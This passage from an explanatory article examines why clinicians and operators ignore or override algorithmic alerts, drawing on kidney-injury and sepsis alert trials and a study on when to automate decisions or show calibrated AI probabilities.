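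Later research gives some support to this last explanation. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 2,208 patients that combined an alert with a bundle of recommended care. Clinicians diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients' outcomes did not improve. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, but fewer injuries got worse and patients took fewer anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can damage the kidneys. Some responses to alerts may therefore be worth encouraging even if most are not.

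Responding more can also do harm. At the two non-teaching hospitals in the trial by Wilson and colleagues, 15.6 percent of patients in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6 percent of the others. The finding needs confirmation, because the researchers grouped the hospitals this way only after seeing the data, and there were only 59 deaths in the alert group and 33 in the other. They found no explanation in the extra fluids, the drugs, the type of clinician who got the alert or the number of other alerts. They suggest that alerts may have distracted clinicians from more important care, or led them to do something unnecessary for fear of being sued.

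In *The rate of acute kidney injury (AKI) alert detection by the attending physicians*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the trial and found an association between patients' prognosis and the share of alerts that reached attending physicians, the senior doctors in charge. This association may not mean that seeing the alerts helped patients, because the trial randomized alerts, not who opened the record, and a senior doctor may open it more often when a patient is getting worse.

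The silent alerts recorded which clinicians opened each record, so an analyst can check for the same association among patients whose alerts nobody saw. If the association is just as strong in those patients, seeing the alerts can't be the cause.

### Sepsis alerts and the problem of bundles

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a better candidate for alerts because early treatment matters. The SCREEN trial, published in 2025, tested sepsis alerts in five Saudi hospitals. The system generated an alert when a patient had at least two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. The alerts were silent in every ward at first, and researchers randomized when staff in each group of wards would start to see them.

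Clinicians paid more attention to the alerts when they could see them. According to Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, nurses acknowledged the alerts for 73 percent of the patients who triggered them, compared with 12 percent on wards where the alerts were meant to be silent. (Some patients had moved between wards.) The figures for physicians were almost the same. But clinicians ordered intravenous fluids within 12 hours for only 14.4 percent of these patients, compared with 6.8 percent on the silent wards, or about one extra order for every eight extra acknowledgements. Tests for lactate, a sign of severe sepsis, were ordered for 14.2 percent, compared with 10.3 percent.

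Most acknowledgements therefore did not lead to these actions. Clinicians may have judged that the patient didn't have sepsis, since the warning signs alone can't establish it. They may have already started treatment, or they may have clicked without reading the alert. To find out whether the overrides were justified, researchers would have to check how many untreated patients with an acknowledged alert turned out to have sepsis.

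The trial also can't show what caused the extra treatment. The protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), required a nurse and a physician to acknowledge each alert, and NEJM Journal Watch reports that the hospitals trained ward clinicians in how to respond. The alert may have caught clinicians' attention, the training may have changed their beliefs, or the built-in response steps may have made treatment easier. Adding wards with the training but only silent alerts would have isolated the effect of the training.

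The effect on deaths is uncertain as well. After statistical adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 percent lower with visible alerts. Before adjustment, the rates were almost the same, at 3.2 percent with visible alerts and 3.1 percent without. This design requires adjustment because wards saw the alerts later in the trial, when 11.8 percent of patients arrived with COVID-19, compared with 5.2 percent in the silent periods. But the conclusion depends heavily on how well the statistical model accounts for that change. More patients with visible alerts also needed emergency resuscitation, began dialysis or caught *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on.

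Other studies link sepsis alerts to better outcomes. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death with alerts. Scientific American describes a machine-learning system called TREWS, which about 2,000 clinicians at five Johns Hopkins sites used in more than 760,000 patient encounters. The results suggested earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths. Such evidence can justify buying an alert system, but it doesn't explain why clinicians leave alerts unanswered. To find out, a hospital still needs to separately vary the alert, the explanation and the effort of responding.

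### When an alert passes through two people

Sepsis alerts often need a nurse to respond before a physician can act. *It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025) studies how nurses' responses affect whether physicians follow the recommended steps of care. Diagnosing a low response rate therefore requires checking both steps. For example, if nurses pass on half the alerts and physicians act on 80 percent of those they hear about, the overall rate is 40 percent. Persuading physicians to act on every alert they hear about would raise it only to 50 percent, while sending every alert directly to them might raise it to 80 percent.

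Comparing prompt and slow nurses could overstate how much they affect the speed of treatment, because nurses probably respond fastest when a patient looks very ill, and physicians would treat that patient quickly anyway. Sending a random half of the alerts to the nurse and the physician at the same time would show how many non-responses come from the handover between them. It would not show whether a nurse who didn't pass on an alert had missed it or had sensibly judged it to be false.

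### Workers and workload

*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2020) reports a field experiment on algorithmic advice with a retail business. Studying people in their own jobs avoids a weakness of online experiments, whose participants have little experience and little to lose. But the rate at which workers follow advice, like the rate at which operators respond to alerts, doesn't show why they sometimes don't. Recording a worker's plan before she sees the advice would identify the cases where the advice could have changed her decision. Randomly giving the algorithm or the worker an extra fact would then show whether her rejections depend on what she alone knows.

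In a laboratory, researchers can also control the workload. *Algorithm Reliance: Fast and Slow*, a laboratory study, builds on research into queues and service times and into why people reject algorithms. Combining the two is useful because workload affects both operators' attention and the tradeoffs they face. A heavy workload can even make an operator follow more alerts, if checking them takes longer than complying.

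Changing only the length of the queue can't separate inattention from a justified override, because it affects the time available both to read alerts and to act on them. A researcher could stop the clock for one group while they read alerts, and for another group while they act on them. If stopping the clock during reading raises the response rate, reading had been taking too much time. If only stopping it during action does, participants had been reading the alerts and rejecting them because acting took too long. Neither change would correct a false belief about the algorithm, so participants whose response rate doesn't rise with either change should next get an explanation of the algorithm.

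### Matching the remedy to the cause

If operators miss alerts that deserve attention, sending fewer alerts may help more than making each one louder. In the earlier case, half the workshop's alerts carry a label, and 27 percent of these are real, compared with 3 percent of the rest. If the manager stops sending the unlabeled alerts and the inattentive operator can take in 400 alerts, she notices 400 of the remaining 500 and catches 108 faults instead of 60. Total costs fall from $610,000 to $370,000, including the cost of the 15 faults that no longer set off an alert.

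But if she overlooks 60 percent of whatever alerts arrive, she will notice only 200 of the 500 and catch 54 faults. Costs still fall, to $560,000, because she makes fewer needless inspections, but the workshop has more breakdowns than before. The manager can find out which assumption is closer to the truth by withholding the unlabeled alerts from a random half of operators and comparing how many labeled ones each group opens.

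Timing is worth testing in the same way. The kidney alert reappeared whenever a clinician opened the record, unless that clinician had recently agreed or disagreed with it. The 6,030 patients generated 226,316 alerts, including silent ones, or about 38 each. A single alert when a physician orders a drug that could harm the kidneys would arrive when she can act on it. In a workshop, the equivalent is an alert when the machine next stops. Operators who are right to leave alerts unread need alerts that take less effort to read, or no alerts at all.

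If operators override alerts because they know something the algorithm doesn't, the best remedy is often to give the algorithm that information. If the informed operator recorded what she knows and the algorithm used it, the workshop could send only the 400 alerts she acts on. Any operator who acted on all of them would then match her total cost of $235,000, and nobody would spend time on the other 600. She should keep her discretion where her knowledge is hard to record, such as how an engine sounds. Before withdrawing alerts, the manager should run the new version silently for a while to check that it separates the machines as well as she does.

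If operators misunderstand the algorithm, training should correct the specific mistaken belief, such as the misinformed operator's theory about her gauge. Sometimes the training has to address operators' overconfidence in their own judgment. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 29 percent of the statements that participants called certainly false were true, and 16 percent of those they called certainly true were false. A record of their own past mistakes seems more likely to help such people than another explanation of the AI. Where operators override alerts to look skilled, or follow them to avoid blame, the employer has to change what it rewards.

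### Choosing what to show and what to automate

A manager can also limit what operators see, or stop them from making some decisions. Agarwal and colleagues developed a method for choosing between these options without first finding out why people respond as they do. It requires an AI with calibrated probabilities, which means that of the statements it rates as 70 percent likely to be true, 70 percent are true.

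The designer first shows people the AI's probability, x, for every case and records how often they are right at each value of x. Agarwal and colleagues call this accuracy V(x). Simply following the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer should automate the decision where V(x) is lower than that, because people are making the AI's answer worse, and let people decide where V(x) is higher, because they are improving on it.

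The designer must then choose how much to tell people about the cases they keep. Full disclosure is best if V is convex, meaning that people do at least as well on average with separate probabilities as with one blended figure. V may not be convex if people put in less effort when the AI reports high confidence. Suppose they are right 80 percent of the time when shown 60 percent and 85 percent of the time when shown 80 percent, but work harder and are right 86 percent of the time when shown 70 percent. If the 60s and 80s are equally common, labeling all of them 70 percent is correct on average and raises accuracy from 82.5 to 86 percent.

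To estimate V, the researchers had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia, with help from GPT-4o and permission to search the web. When the AI gave a probability of 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent that automation would have achieved. But when it gave a probability below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better by following it. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement rated 100 percent than on one rated 50 percent, but this drop in effort was too small to make hiding the probabilities worthwhile.

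The researchers used these estimates to predict how accurate five policies would be, then tested the policies on about 2,000 other people. The times in the table include no time for automated statements.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Average time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
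| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Automating every statement would have been right about 73.3 percent of the time, so people did improve accuracy, but only on the cases where the AI was unsure. Showing them the AI's probability on those cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. The gain was small because an uncertain prediction contains little information. When people had to make every decision, showing the probability as one of three levels worked as well as showing the exact figure. A workshop that can't automate inspections may therefore lose little by labeling alerts red, yellow or green instead of showing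 exact probabilities.

The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results, which is impressive because the researchers made them after observing only one of the policies. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. The largest error, for people working without the AI, suggests that this assumption isn't quite true. Statements that were easy for the AI were probably a little easier for people too, so people did better on them than the method assumed.

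Accuracy is the wrong goal for most alerts, because a missed fault costs far more than a needless inspection. But the designer can replace V with another measure, such as the average cost of an operator's decisions at each level of risk. In the workshop, the manager would then leave decisions to the informed operator, whose choices cost less than inspecting after every alert, and schedule inspections automatically for the other two.

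The same estimates can help when the algorithm improves. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy would leave far fewer statements to people, though still a substantial share, and would be barely more accurate than automating everything. Instead of running a new experiment, they assumed that people would be as accurate as before at any given probability. That may be too optimistic if the statements a better AI still classifies with low confidence are also the ones people find hardest, so it would be worth testing people on a sample of those statements before relying on the new policy.
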